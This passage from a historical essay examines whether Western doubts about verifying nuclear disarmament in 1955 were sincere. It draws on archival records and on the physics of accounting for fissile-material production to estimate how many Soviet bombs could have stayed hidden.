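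A hidden nuclear stock cannot explain why the ceiling had to rise, since by 1956 the Soviet Union was offering conventional cuts that did not depend on a nuclear ban. The Western delegate who replied to Gromyko listed this broken link between nuclear and conventional disarmament as a Soviet retreat from the 10 May proposal. If both sides kept their bombs, a few extra hidden Soviet ones would not have made it dangerous for each to have an army of 1.5 million. The West could still object that it had no adequate way to check the number of soldiers, and the same delegate did say that the Soviet government had not met the Western position on control. But this is a different and weaker objection, and it does not explain the higher ceiling either.

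In a July 1960 debate reported in Hansard (1960), Noel-Baker said the US Defense Department had refused to go below 2.1 million troops in that year's talks because it could not man its overseas bases with fewer. He did not cite a document, and he was describing 1960, not 1955. He also argued that distrust of the Soviet Union was a reason to want the old ceilings back, since they would take away most of the army that Western Europe feared. His point has force as far as numbers go, but after equal cuts Soviet troops would still have been next door to Germany while most American ones were across the Atlantic. That may be a good reason to refuse equal ceilings, but it has nothing to do with verification.

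### The difficulty the West already knew about

Lloyd's reply to Noel-Baker shows that by June 1954 the British government knew a nuclear ban had become much harder to enforce, and Lloyd stood by the government's offer in the same reply. Clemens and Griffiths add that the West had insisted for years that states could hide nuclear stocks. The Soviet Union came round to this view on 10 May 1955.

On 1 March 1955 Winston Churchill, then prime minister, told the Commons that a quantity of plutonium perhaps too small to fill the box on the table in front of him would be enough to give world domination to any great power that alone possessed it. Noel-Baker quoted the passage in both his book and his lecture. Later that month the US delegation warned the Subcommittee that nobody could guarantee the removal of every weapon. Yet on 19 April Britain and France offered to start the nuclear ban once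 states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts, instead of waiting for all of them, as previously proposed.

A government that saw hidden stocks as a decisive objection would hardly have offered to bring the ban forward. Nutting told the Commons that the offer was meant to answer the Soviet complaint that the West was leaving nuclear disarmament until last. That makes sense as bargaining, but it also shows that British ministers did not yet treat hidden stocks as a reason to avoid a ban.

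The difficulty was getting worse, because both powers produced more fissile material every year and any uncertainty in the accounts grew with the total. A government might therefore have judged the risk tolerable in 1954 and intolerable by late 1955. But much less than a year passed between the April compromise and the September reservation, and one summer's production could not have changed the problem very much. If something did change in those months, it was more likely a government's understanding of the problem than the problem itself.

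Noel-Baker had an answer for people who found the risk intolerable. He thought waiting for an instrument that could detect a shielded bomb might mean waiting decades or for ever, while more states built weapons. He proposed to abolish bombers and missiles, which inspectors could find because nobody could build or test them in secret, and to cut armies until no state could exploit a hidden bomb, so that governments would have little reason to hide one. This is a sensible way to reduce the danger, although a ship or a civil aircraft can also carry a bomb. But it does little to support his charge against the Western governments of 1955, because neither side's terms that spring abolished bombers, and Moch did not propose abolishing the means of delivery until 1960.

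### How others took up the charge

Noel-Baker was already a considerable authority on disarmament when his charge became widely known. In its 1959 *Award ceremony speech*, the Nobel committee praised him as probably the person who knew most about the subject, and mentioned *The Arms Race*. He repeated the charge in the 1960 debate, where he named 1925, 1932 and 1955 as the three real chances to end the arms race since the First World War, and said he regretted the part a British government had played each time.

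In the same speech Noel-Baker quoted *Disarmament*, a short history of the talks that Nutting published in 1959, three years after resigning from the government over the Suez invasion. Nutting warned that a "gaunt, grey giant", the Ministry of Defence, hovered behind each delegation, the Soviet one as well as his own. This supports a reading in which delegates such as Nutting and Moch meant what they offered, but the military departments at home did not want them to succeed. Noel-Baker believed this of the Pentagon, although the quotation can't establish it for any particular decision, and it doesn't show that Western doubts about inspection were false.

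Soviet historians made a narrower complaint, that the United States and Canada had never approved the Anglo-French compromise on timing and had waited to see the Soviet reply first. They took this as evidence that Washington had kept a way out. The complaint supports the charge against the United States, but it weakens the charge that the West as a whole made an offer and then went back on it.

Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament delegation in Geneva for more than a decade, gave the episode its widest audience in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She treated the mid-1950s as a lost opportunity, within a larger account in which both superpowers attached what Nogee had called jokers to their proposals and neither truly wanted to disarm. She concluded from this tactic, more harshly than Nogee had, that the two rivals shared an interest in continuing the arms race at everyone else's expense.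 Evangelista later made the American side of the case more precise by treating it as Deadlock.

Historians who have since read British and American files are more sceptical that an agreement was ever close. Some doubt it because they find that the Western governments were hesitant to commit to any real disarmament, so they reject Noel-Baker's view that the talks nearly succeeded but agree with much of what he said about motives.

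### Does the conclusion follow?

Noel-Baker's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that if a difficulty did not stop a government from making an offer, it could not later have been the reason for withdrawing the offer. This is often true, but it fails in at least two situations.

One possible explanation is that Western officials changed their minds, and that both the April offer and the September doubt were sincere. Stassen had begun a full review of American policy in March, and officials who look hard at a problem for the first time may conclude that they had been careless about it. The Soviet government had also just conceded in writing that inspectors could not prevent secret manufacture. The public record does not rule this explanation out, but the timing is awkward for it. No Western government announced a finding about hidden stocks between April and September that would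 explain the change, and the doubt began to matter only after the Soviet Union had accepted the proposed numbers.

The other possibility is that the Western governments knew the flaw but were not troubled by it, because they assumed the Soviet Union would refuse the offer, as it had refused others for years. Foreign Office papers suggest that British officials meant the spring terms partly as a test of Soviet sincerity. When the Soviet Union did not refuse, the flaw became important. In this case the September doubt could be entirely honest, and any dishonesty would lie in the earlier offer to abolish weapons under an inspection system that those governments did not trust. The fourth premise therefore shows that the offer and the doubt do not fit together well, but it doesn't show which of them was insincere.

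This is a problem for Noel-Baker, who claimed both that agreement was within reach in May 1955 and that the Western governments did not really want it. If the offer was a bluff, the Soviet Union accepted something that nobody had been ready to give, and no treaty was lost. He can keep both claims only by distinguishing between Western officials. British and French negotiators might have meant the offer, while American defence officials might have been unwilling to honour it.

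The official defence has a similar problem. Macmillan said that the obstacle was the Soviet refusal to accept adequate control, which implies that a treaty was possible if the Soviet Union gave way on access, timing and the veto. Other defenders say that no inspector could have found a hidden stock. If they are right, no Soviet concession could have provided "effective control", and the Western governments were offering to abolish nuclear weapons on terms that could never have been met. Macmillan's answer was honest only if he had in mind a standard of inspection short of perfection, and he did not tell Warbey what that standard was.

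The public record shows that Britain and France made a definite offer with control as a condition from the start, and that the Soviet Union accepted the disarmament but not the control. The United States withdrew its support for the whole offer, although the public record shows nothing it had learned about hidden stocks since March. This discredits the claim that verification was the only obstacle, and the later rise in the force ceilings weakens that claim further. It does not show that the nuclear doubt was a pretext, because a government that had sincerely come to hold that doubt in the summer of 1955 could have acted the same way.

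## How much fissile material could have been hidden

Western doubts about verification were correct. In 1955 no inspection system could have shown that the Soviet Union or the United States had given up all its nuclear weapons. Even with good access, inspectors could have missed enough material for about ten to more than a hundred Soviet bombs. The limits were physical and would have applied to any state with a nuclear programme of that size. How much this mattered depends on what states were being asked to give up.

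### Why inspectors count instead of searching

The plutonium core of a bomb is small enough to hold in one hand. It gives off radiation, but instruments can detect this only from nearby, and thick concrete or earth absorbs most of it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told a senator at a closed hearing in 1946 that the instrument needed to find an atomic bomb hidden in a city was a screwdriver, to open every crate.

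A hidden stock also keeps for a very long time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that many later weapons use to increase their yield, decays much faster. Half of it is gone in about twelve years, so a state would have to keep making it or accept weaker weapons.

Material accounting avoids the search. Inspectors work through four steps:

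1. They estimate how much fissile material the state has ever produced.
2. They subtract what it has used up or lost, for example in test explosions and waste.
3. They measure what remains in weapons, stores and factories.
4. They compare the two results.

The inventory difference is the gap between the amount of fissile material in the records and the amount measured. It may mean that someone has stolen or hidden material, but it may also mean that plutonium has stuck to the inside of pipes or that a clerk misread a gauge years earlier.

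A government that wanted to keep secret bombs would alter its production logs to match the stock it handed over, so inspectors learn little from records that balance. They need an estimate of past production that doesn't depend on the government's claims, and the error in that estimate determines how much material could be missing without anyone noticing.

### Estimating past production

When a reactor runs on natural uranium, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. If the operators remove the fuel early, as bomb-makers prefer, they get about 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat that the reactor produces for a day:

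$$\text{plutonium in grams} \approx 0.9 \times \text{power in megawatts} \times \text{days of operation}$$

A 300-megawatt reactor that runs for 300 days makes about 81 kg of plutonium, enough for 16 bombs at 5 kg each. If the operators falsely claim that the reactor was shut for 60 of those days, their declaration will be short by 16 kg, enough for three bombs. Inspectors can calculate a reactor's power from the flow of cooling water and the rise in its temperature, but for past years they would need the old flow and temperature records, which the same operators kept.

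American analysts could estimate Soviet plutonium production without Soviet records by measuring krypton-85 in the air. When chemists dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, the fuel releases this radioactive gas, which stays in the atmosphere for years. Analysts could subtract what Western plants had released and attribute the rest to the Soviet Union. The result covered all Soviet plants, including any the West had not located, but it was sensitive to small errors. If the West had released five times as much krypton as the Soviet Union, a 5 per cent error in the Western figure would produce a 25 per cent error in the Soviet one.

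Highly enriched uranium needs a different calculation. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs something like 90 per cent. An enrichment plant splits its uranium feed into a small enriched product and a large quantity of depleted waste, called tails. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the amount that comes out, so

$$\frac{\text{product}}{\text{feed}} = \frac{x_f - x_t}{x_p - x_t}$$

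where $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_t$ are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails.

Suppose inspectors know that a plant has received 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium. If the waste, or tails, contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the plant has made about 4.6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. If it contains 0.2 per cent, the plant has made about 5.7 tonnes. A state could therefore hide enough uranium for 44 weapons, at 25 kg each, by reporting 0.3 per cent when the true figure was 0.2.

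Inspectors can narrow this down by estimating how much work the plant has done, which engineers measure in separative work units. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units when the tails are at 0.3 per cent and about 227 when they are at 0.2 per cent, because extracting more from the same feed takes more work. The early plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which used so much electricity that power bills give a rough idea of the work done. Inspectors who know both the feed and the work can calculate the tails. Sampling the tails is better still, if the state has kept them.

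Losses are the next problem. Some plutonium stays in the waste from chemical separation, and machining a bomb core leaves scrap. Nobody measured the early waste very carefully, since the urgent job was to make bombs. If a state that has produced 10 tonnes says it lost 3 per cent when it lost 1 per cent, it can secretly keep 200 kg of plutonium, enough for 40 bombs.

Finally, every measurement has some error, but random errors largely cancel out. If technicians weigh a thousand batches and each weighing is wrong by 5 per cent in a random direction, the total will typically be wrong by less than 0.2 per cent. But a scale that always reads 2 per cent low makes the total 2 per cent too low, however many batches they weigh. Consistent errors like this matter most in reconstructing old production, because a plant often used the same instruments and assumptions for years.

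If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 3 per cent for reactor power, 3 per cent for plutonium made per unit of heat and 2 per cent for losses, this gives

$$u = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5 per cent. That is a good result for inspectors who can read all the records and trust them.

### From an error to a number of weapons

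Suppose inspectors estimate that a state has produced a quantity $P$ of fissile material, with a fractional uncertainty of $u$. They can't distinguish a true total of $P$ from a total of $P(1-u)$. A state that has really produced $P$ can therefore declare $P(1-u)$, hand over all of that and keep $uP$. If each weapon needs a mass $m$, the number of weapons it could hide is

$$N = \frac{P \times u}{m}$$

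An uncertainty of 5 per cent in 10 tonnes of plutonium is 500 kg, enough for 100 weapons at 5 kg each.

A hundred weapons could go undetected, but this doesn't mean that anyone has hidden them. Hiding them would also be risky. If the standard error is 5 per cent and inspectors raise an alarm when the gap exceeds twice that, a state that hides 5 per cent has about a one in six chance of setting off the alarm, and one that hides 10 per cent has an even chance. Those odds might deter a cautious government, but a rival about to destroy its own last bomb would probably worry more about the five in six chance that a state could hide 5 per cent undetected.

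The Soviet plutonium stock in 1955 was much smaller than 10 tonnes. Two tonnes is a reasonable estimate, with one and three as rough limits. The Soviet Union made its plutonium at a closed site in the Urals, then called Chelyabinsk-40. A 100-megawatt reactor started there in 1948, and three more, each designed for 300 megawatts, followed in 1950, 1951 and 1952. Running constantly at design power, the four reactors would have produced about 4,300 megawatt-years by the middle of 1955. If they ran four-fifths of the time, they had made a little over one tonne of plutonium. Engineers also raised the power above the design figure during these years, so the true total was probably higher.

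| Soviet plutonium produced by mid-1955 | 5 per cent uncertainty | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 10 bombs | 20 bombs | 40 bombs |
| 2 tonnes | 20 bombs | 40 bombs | 80 bombs |
| 3 tonnes | 30 bombs | 60 bombs | 120 bombs |

The left-hand column assumes inspectors have complete and honest operating records. The right-hand column is closer to what Western governments faced in 1955, since they had no reliable list of Soviet plants and the American U-2 spy plane did not fly over the Soviet Union until July 1956. The table leaves out highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union was also making. Early uranium production is harder to estimate, but including it would raise every figure.

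The uncertainty applied to both sides. The United States had about twelve times as many weapons, so a 5 per cent error would have concealed 121 American bombs but only 10 Soviet ones. On these figures Moscow had more reason to fear a hidden stock. But an American president would have found it harder than a Soviet leader to keep a hundred bombs secret, because Congress, the press or any of thousands of employees who could change jobs and talk might have exposed them. This difference in openness, rather than in physics, made hidden stocks mainly a Western worry.

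### What people knew in 1953-1955

Well before the London session, American officials' own advisers had told them that abolishing every bomb was the wrong goal. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the other members as Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war; Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment; John Dickey of Dartmouth College; and Allen Dulles of the CIA, the brother of the future secretary of state.

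In its January 1953 report, quoted in NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the panel warned that each side might soon be able to knock the other out in a single surprise attack. It argued that arms control should aim to remove that ability. This was "not the same thing as eliminating all atomic bombs", because atomic bombs could decide a war only if an attacker delivered them in large numbers. The panel estimated that the United States would need well over a thousand against the Soviet Union. It suggested reducing stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side had to fear a knockout, and accepted that some bombs would remain and that someone might still use them.

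The panel also estimated that the Soviet Union might need anywhere from 600 to 15,000 bombs to destroy the American economy beyond recovery, depending on how well American air defences worked. An earlier, cruder estimate of 200, in the 1950 strategy paper NSC 68, assumed that half the bombs would reach their targets and that destroying a hundred cities would be enough.

The panel could tolerate some hidden weapons because the 20 to 80 Soviet bombs that could go undetected are well below any of these thresholds. NuclearPolicy101 says the panel wanted any limits on fissile material to rely on unintrusive verification, because the Soviet Union would probably reject anything else. The panel was therefore recommending less inspection along with a less ambitious goal. The blogger johnw reports in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* that the panel also advised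 the government to stop working through the UN Disarmament Commission, since it saw no prospect of progress there.

This reasoning had a serious weakness, which became clearer as the hydrogen bomb developed. When Eisenhower was considering an international bank of fissile material in 1953, Lewis Strauss, his chief adviser on atomic energy, warned him that hydrogen bombs need only a fraction of the fissile material that ordinary atomic bombs do for the same explosive power. A hidden 200 kg of plutonium was therefore a much greater threat once its owner knew how to make hydrogen bombs. The number of hidden weapons would stay about the same, but each could destroy a whole city and its surroundings.

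The American warning to the Subcommittee in March 1955, as the Eisenhower Library quotes it, contains no estimate of how much fissile material could have been hidden. It is therefore unclear whether the delegation was worried about five bombs or five hundred. Without an estimate, nobody could say how much inspection would have to improve.

The standard in the press was even less precise. In February 1955 American officials told reporters that atomic control would need an "airtight inspection plan", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. If "airtight" meant that inspectors could account for every bomb's worth of past production, no plan could have met the standard. $N$ falls below one only when the uncertainty is smaller than one weapon's worth of material, which for two tonnes of plutonium is a quarter of one per cent of total production.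 Eisenhower also said that February that he would accept a foolproof system, but he later lost faith that one was possible.

Figures entered public discussion in 1957 and 1958, when congressional hearings examined the inspection system that the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would use to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. According to NuclearPolicy101, the hearings established that even under strict inspection, as much as 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production and about 2 per cent of used reactor fuel could go unaccounted for. Inspectors would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened. The percentages applied to plants that inspectors would be visiting. Material made before any inspector arrived would be harder to account for, so Noel-Baker's assumption in 1958 that a state might keep 10 or 20 per cent of its bombs was reasonable.

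### What the Soviet Union admitted on 10 May

In its proposal, as quoted by the Eisenhower Library, the Soviet government recognised "possibilities beyond the reach of international control for evading control" and for organising the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons. This passage concerns making weapons in secret, not keeping old ones, although it has often been treated as a Soviet admission that inspectors could not find hidden stocks.

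The surrounding text explains how the Soviet government thought this would happen. A state could run reactors for peaceful purposes, which would produce ever larger quantities of explosive material as a by-product. In breach of its agreements, it could accumulate this material and turn it into bombs fairly quickly, even with international control formally in place. An aggressor could in this way build up a stock for a surprise attack. The passage therefore covers stocks that a state builds up by cheating after the treaty has begun, but not bombs that already existed in May 1955 and that a government might fail to declare.

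Clemens and Griffiths therefore go slightly beyond what the Soviet Union said when they write that it had accepted the Western view on hidden stocks. Still, the Soviet argument makes the Western one hard to deny. If inspectors could not stop a state from diverting material at reactors they were watching, they could hardly work out what it had diverted at reactors they had never seen.

The Soviet remedy resembled Oppenheimer's in that its fixed posts were meant to detect preparations for an attack, whatever bombs a state might have. But the panel had concluded that some bombs would have to remain, while both the Soviet and the Western plans of 1955 ended in abolishing nuclear weapons, the measure that hidden stocks made most dangerous.

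### Later tests of the same problem

Governments and inspectors have since tried to account for fissile material under much better conditions than anyone could have hoped for in 1955. The best-documented case is the United States. In 1996 the Department of Energy published an account of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium that the government had produced or acquired since 1944. It recorded 3.4 tonnes as lost in waste and an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes. That difference is only 2.5 per cent of the total, but it is enough for 560 bombs at 5 kg each. A revised account in 2012 reduced it to 2.4 tonnes, or 480 bombs.

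The uranium account was more accurate. Out of 1,045 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, the department could not reconcile 3.2 tonnes, or 0.3 per cent. The lower percentage makes sense, since operators can weigh and analyse enriched uranium as it leaves the plant, but can only calculate how much plutonium is in reactor fuel until they dissolve it. Still, 3.2 tonnes is enough for 128 weapons at 25 kg each.

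There is no good reason to think these weapons exist. The gap can come from errors in estimating early reactor output and from material stuck in old equipment. But the gap remained even though the American accountants had their own records, decades to study them and no wish to deceive themselves. Foreign inspectors would have had none of these advantages.

Accounting can also fail at a single plant. In the mid-1960s the American authorities could not explain the loss of roughly 100 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a private company in Pennsylvania that had to admit inspectors. At the request of a congressional committee, the General Accounting Office (1967) reviewed how the company and the Atomic Energy Commission kept track of such material. People have argued ever since over whether someone diverted the uranium to Israel or it went into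 waste and pipework.

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of material. President F. W. de Klerk acknowledged the weapons in March 1993. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have made. At first their results did not match the declaration. After further work on the records and the depleted uranium tails, they concluded in 1993 that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

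The small scale of South Africa's programme helped the inspectors. Its enrichment plant had made about a tonne of highly enriched uranium, and each bomb used about 55 kg, so an uncertainty of 5 per cent would have been 50 kg, less than one bomb's worth. The government also wanted the world to believe it and let inspectors go almost anywhere. Using South Africa as proof that inspectors could have verified Soviet disarmament means assuming that the Soviet government would have behaved like de Klerk's.

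Inspectors can also use material accounting to show that a state has lied, even if they can't find what it has hidden. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the site, and the ages of the plutonium indicated that North Korea had done so several times. The inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb. Under an abolition treaty, such evidence would have been enough to stop the other side from destroying its last weapons, if it had come in time.

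The newest method, which the American physicist Steve Fetter described in 1993 and called nuclear archaeology, does not rely on written records. Many plutonium reactors have a graphite core that contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons passing through the graphite gradually change the proportions of the different forms, or isotopes, of these elements. A laboratory can measure the proportions in a small sample, calculate how many neutrons have passed through it and, with a model of the reactor, estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. American researchers tested the method on a British power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales, and their estimate came within a few per cent of the recorded output.

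Graphite is much harder to forge than a logbook. But inspectors can use the method only on reactors they know about, and only if the state has kept the core. Reactors that made tritium as well as plutonium are also difficult to assess, because the graphite records neutron exposure, not what the operators used the neutrons for. The method was not available to the Subcommittee in 1955, and even if it had been, an error of a few per cent would still have let the Soviet Union hide around ten bombs.

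### What the blind spot ruled out

A hundred hidden bombs would have mattered most if the other side had none. If the United States had destroyed its entire arsenal and the Soviet Union had secretly kept a hundred bombs, Moscow could have threatened every large American city without fear of nuclear retaliation. If the United States had kept 2,422 bombs, a hundred undeclared Soviet ones would have equalled about 4 per cent of that stock, and discovering them would have given American planners little reason to change their war plans.

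In the cases in between, the risk from hidden bombs grows as the permitted number falls. If each side agreed to keep 1,000 bombs, a hundred hidden ones would give the cheating side a 10 per cent advantage. If each kept 200, the same hundred would give it a 50 per cent advantage, and hidden stocks would start to matter a good deal. A state can stop reducing at any point where it no longer trusts the accounts. This is essentially what the Oppenheimer panel recommended.

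The plan on the table in spring 1955 already went some way towards this. By the time the nuclear ban began, the Soviet Union would have discharged about 3.2 million men, while the United States would still have had all its existing bombs. So hidden stocks were a reason to hesitate at that point or to rewrite the later stages, but not to give up the earlier cuts. In the West's defence, the Soviet Union might have refused to disband three million soldiers without a promise that the American bombs would go too. But the Western governments could have found out by proposing the first part alone.

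A cut-off would also have been much less affected by this problem, because it leaves existing stocks in place and so does not require inspectors to account for past production. In 1961 an American panel under James Perkins studied how inspectors might verify one. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff* proposes a system with about 450 technical staff, 350 of them in the Soviet Union, costing about $10 million a year. If inspectors had good intelligence and could visit suspicious sites as well as declared plants, the panel expected to hold Soviet cheating to about 2 per cent of the existing stock each year. It considered this a relatively small military risk, with very little effect on the strategic balance.

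The panel limited its conclusion to the cut-off on its own and said that someone should examine the question again if a treaty also reduced stockpiles. It made the same point about China, whose production in the coming decade would not directly endanger either power "if their remaining stockpiles are not reduced". Small undeclared stocks worried these experts only if the large declared ones were going to be reduced.

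The 1961 findings don't transfer perfectly to 1955. By 1961 the United States had photographed much of the Soviet Union from the air and was starting to do so from space. On 10 May the Soviet Union had also not offered the access that the panel called indispensable. Verifying a cut-off in 1955 would have required a major Soviet concession on where inspectors could go. A government can make that kind of concession, but no concession would have been enough to measure past production.

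A ban on testing hydrogen bombs was easier still to verify. Vannevar Bush suggested one in 1952, before the United States had tested its first, arguing that such large explosions would be impossible to hide and that a ban would need no inspectors, as johnw recounts. Undeclared plutonium would not have made such a ban harder to verify. Yet in June 1955 Eisenhower approved an interagency finding that a moratorium was not in the American interest and that the United States should agree to one only within a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards, according to the Eisenhower Library. This made one of the easiest measures to verify depend on one of the hardest. The claim that a moratorium was not in the American interest was a separate objection that inspection could not have answered.

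In the General Assembly debate at the end of 1955, the delegate from Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither alliance, recalled that the powers had generally accepted maximum force levels and had agreed on much of a staged plan. According to the United Nations record, he said that a new approach had then emerged, based on the technical difficulty of supervising "the elimination of nuclear weapons", and that this had become the main source of controversy. He added that nobody had completely rejected any proposal, which is consistent with Stassen's choice of a reservation over a withdrawal.

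The American officials who asked for an airtight plan in February 1955 also objected that abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the counterweight to the Soviet Union's mass armies. Better accounting of fissile material could not have resolved that objection, but the Anglo-French plan addressed much of it by proposing to cut those armies first.

### What delay cost

Because $N$ grows with $P$, each year's production enlarged the possible hidden stock. Outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal rise eightfold between 1955 and 1960, to about 1,600 warheads, so 5 per cent of the arsenal grew from 10 weapons to 80. The Oppenheimer panel had warned the government in its 1953 report that a thousand Soviet bombs "might be only a few years away" and that five thousand might follow a few years later.

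Estimating methods have improved, but not enough to offset this growth. Independent estimates put total Soviet and Russian production of weapon-grade plutonium at about 145 tonnes, give or take 8. Those 8 tonnes would make 1,600 bombs at 5 kg each, about eight times the whole Soviet arsenal of 1955. To limit the uncertainty to 20 bombs' worth, inspectors would have to know the total to within 0.07 per cent. In 1955, with a total of two tonnes, 5 per cent would have been enough.

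A government that sincerely worried about hidden stocks therefore had a strong reason to want production to stop early, even if it thought abolition was impossible. The United States eventually proposed such a cut-off. According to NuclearPolicy101, Dulles told Congress in 1956 that it would help to prevent the Soviet Union from acquiring enough material for "a completely devastating attack". His argument is close to the Oppenheimer panel's reasoning. The United States also stood to gain because it had a much larger stock, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. The Perkins panel noted this apparent advantage in 1961, but would not draw a final conclusion without a proper military study.

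## What American officials said in private

Before the London session opened, American officials were already arguing in secret about a cut-off and about whether they wanted any disarmament at all. The State Department has published many of their memoranda, along with minutes of the National Security Council, where the president heard from his advisers on foreign and military policy. These papers show more reliably than the public record whether the doubts about verification were sincere and whether they were decisive.

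The minutes need to be read with some caution. A staff member, usually S. Everett Gleason, wrote them up the next day, so most of the wording is his. The officials were also competing for the president's support, and the editors left out some passages. But the officials' remarks were not meant for the newspapers or the Soviet delegation.

### Doubts before the Soviet proposal

Since July 1951 American disarmament policy had rested on NSC 112, a National Security Council paper. *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), a Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of 30 April, quoted the NSC 112 rule that the "first step" in regulating arms had to be an international agreement. Within two months the Chiefs no longer wanted to negotiate such an agreement.

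On 23 June 1954, twelve days after Britain and France proposed their plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) advised Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, that the United States should stop trying to reach agreements with Moscow until Soviet conduct changed. They thought the Iron Curtain would make any inspection system meaningless and that the Soviet government would break whatever it signed. They listed eight ways it could show a change of attitude, and said that even some of them would be enough. The list included freeing German and Japanese prisoners, letting the satellite states choose their own governments, and showing a willingness to make peace treaties with Germany and Austria. The Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to neutralise American atomic superiority by about 1959, and they wanted the West to press its demands before then.

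Even a perfect detector would have resolved only the Chiefs' complaint about inspection. They also wanted to use American superiority while it lasted, which was a reason to avoid any treaty that reduced it, however well inspectors could enforce it.

American officials already had doubts about hidden stocks on 4 January 1955, four months before the Soviet proposal, when Dulles, Wilson and Strauss met with their staffs to review NSC 112. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), Major General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department said that nobody could account fully for past production of fissile material, so no control plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. He thought the United States would endanger the free nations by continuing to say it wanted to eliminate them. Strauss, whose Atomic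 Energy Commission had examined the question from a technical standpoint, agreed that nobody could ever be sure the weapons were gone.

These officials had no Soviet concession to evade, and they were right about the physics. Their doubt was sincere and relevant to a ban on nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1955, the American government put its name to Western papers on nuclear disarmament after two of the three departments concerned had concluded that nobody could verify abolition. The public record left open whether the Western offer or the later doubt was insincere, but for the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, it was the offer.

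The Defense Department had other objections too. Robert Anderson, Wilson's deputy, expected the United States to keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union would. He also feared that American industry would lose its ability to switch quickly to making weapons, an ability he thought a totalitarian state would always have. Wilson did not believe in partial agreements, because he thought the parties would cheat, and he wanted to settle the causes of war first. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, summed up the Defense paper as a claim that no disarmament would be in the American interest for the foreseeable future. By that account, verification hardly mattered to the department. Anderson's own summary was milder and treated verification as the main problem. He said that if nobody could design a control system proof against evasion, the United States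 should not settle for a less safe one.

Loper's paper also suggested drafting a plan so as to make it "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union", which closely fits Nogee's account of jokers. Gerard Smith, a State Department adviser on atomic energy, asked whether the committee supported this Defense concept. Defense Secretary Wilson rejected it and said he wanted a plan that both sides could accept. Dulles said that if anyone disagreed with making an honest effort, the president would have to decide. Loper then explained that the services thought no plan would serve American interests until Soviet intentions changed, and that he was not recommending an unfair one.

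Strauss preferred a plan in which the United States would make no nuclear reductions until both sides had disclosed their forces and inspectors had checked the disclosures. He pointed out that if the Soviet Union refused, the world would blame it for the lack of progress. He also thought the right pressure might persuade it to accept. Neither remark proves that his plan was a sham, since a negotiator can expect a proposal to be refused and still be content if it is accepted.

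Bowie made the most practical suggestion, which was to start small by testing inspection on a halt to nuclear fuel production. Dulles was inclined to side with Loper, who thought the Soviet Union could more easily prove its good intentions in other fields. The State Department revived Bowie's idea in a paper of 7 February, which listed a production halt with adequate inspection among the first steps worth studying. The Defense Department had meanwhile asked for a comprehensive plan covering all arms and armed forces, under a control organ that would own all atomic material. Defense had the gravest doubts about inspection, yet it was asking for the treaty that would be hardest to inspect. It may have feared that a partial treaty would leave the Soviet army untouched. But a comprehensive plan was also the least likely to be agreed, and Loper's paper makes it hard to dismiss the possibility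 that Defense wanted one for that reason.

### Eisenhower and the foolproof system

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower said on 10 February 1955 that he would immediately accept nuclear abolition under a foolproof system, but had become convinced that nobody could devise one. He had therefore returned to the established American position, which linked nuclear disarmament to conventional disarmament. He repeated this at the end of the meeting.

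Eisenhower had a selfish reason to mean what he said, since verified abolition of nuclear weapons would have restored an old American advantage. He told the Council that before the new weapons, the United States had such a superior industrial base that no enemy could expect to destroy it. Dulles had explained in January that the president wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, even without cuts in conventional forces, because American industry could then deter a general war or help to win one.

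In January Wilson asked whether the president still held this view now that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear weapon, so the president's colleagues knew his opinion might be shifting. By 10 February the president had given up on a foolproof ban, three months before the Soviet Union accepted the Western ceilings. Nobody expected an agreement at that point, so he cannot have been looking for a way out of one.

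Eisenhower's doubt was therefore sincere and, on nuclear abolition, probably decisive. It was also extreme, because he was asking for certainty. At the same meeting, Dulles warned about people who wanted an absolutely foolproof system before taking any step. He said their point might be valid, but doing nothing also carried grave risks. Eisenhower replied with the story of Carthage, which trusted Roman promises, gave up its weapons and was then attacked.

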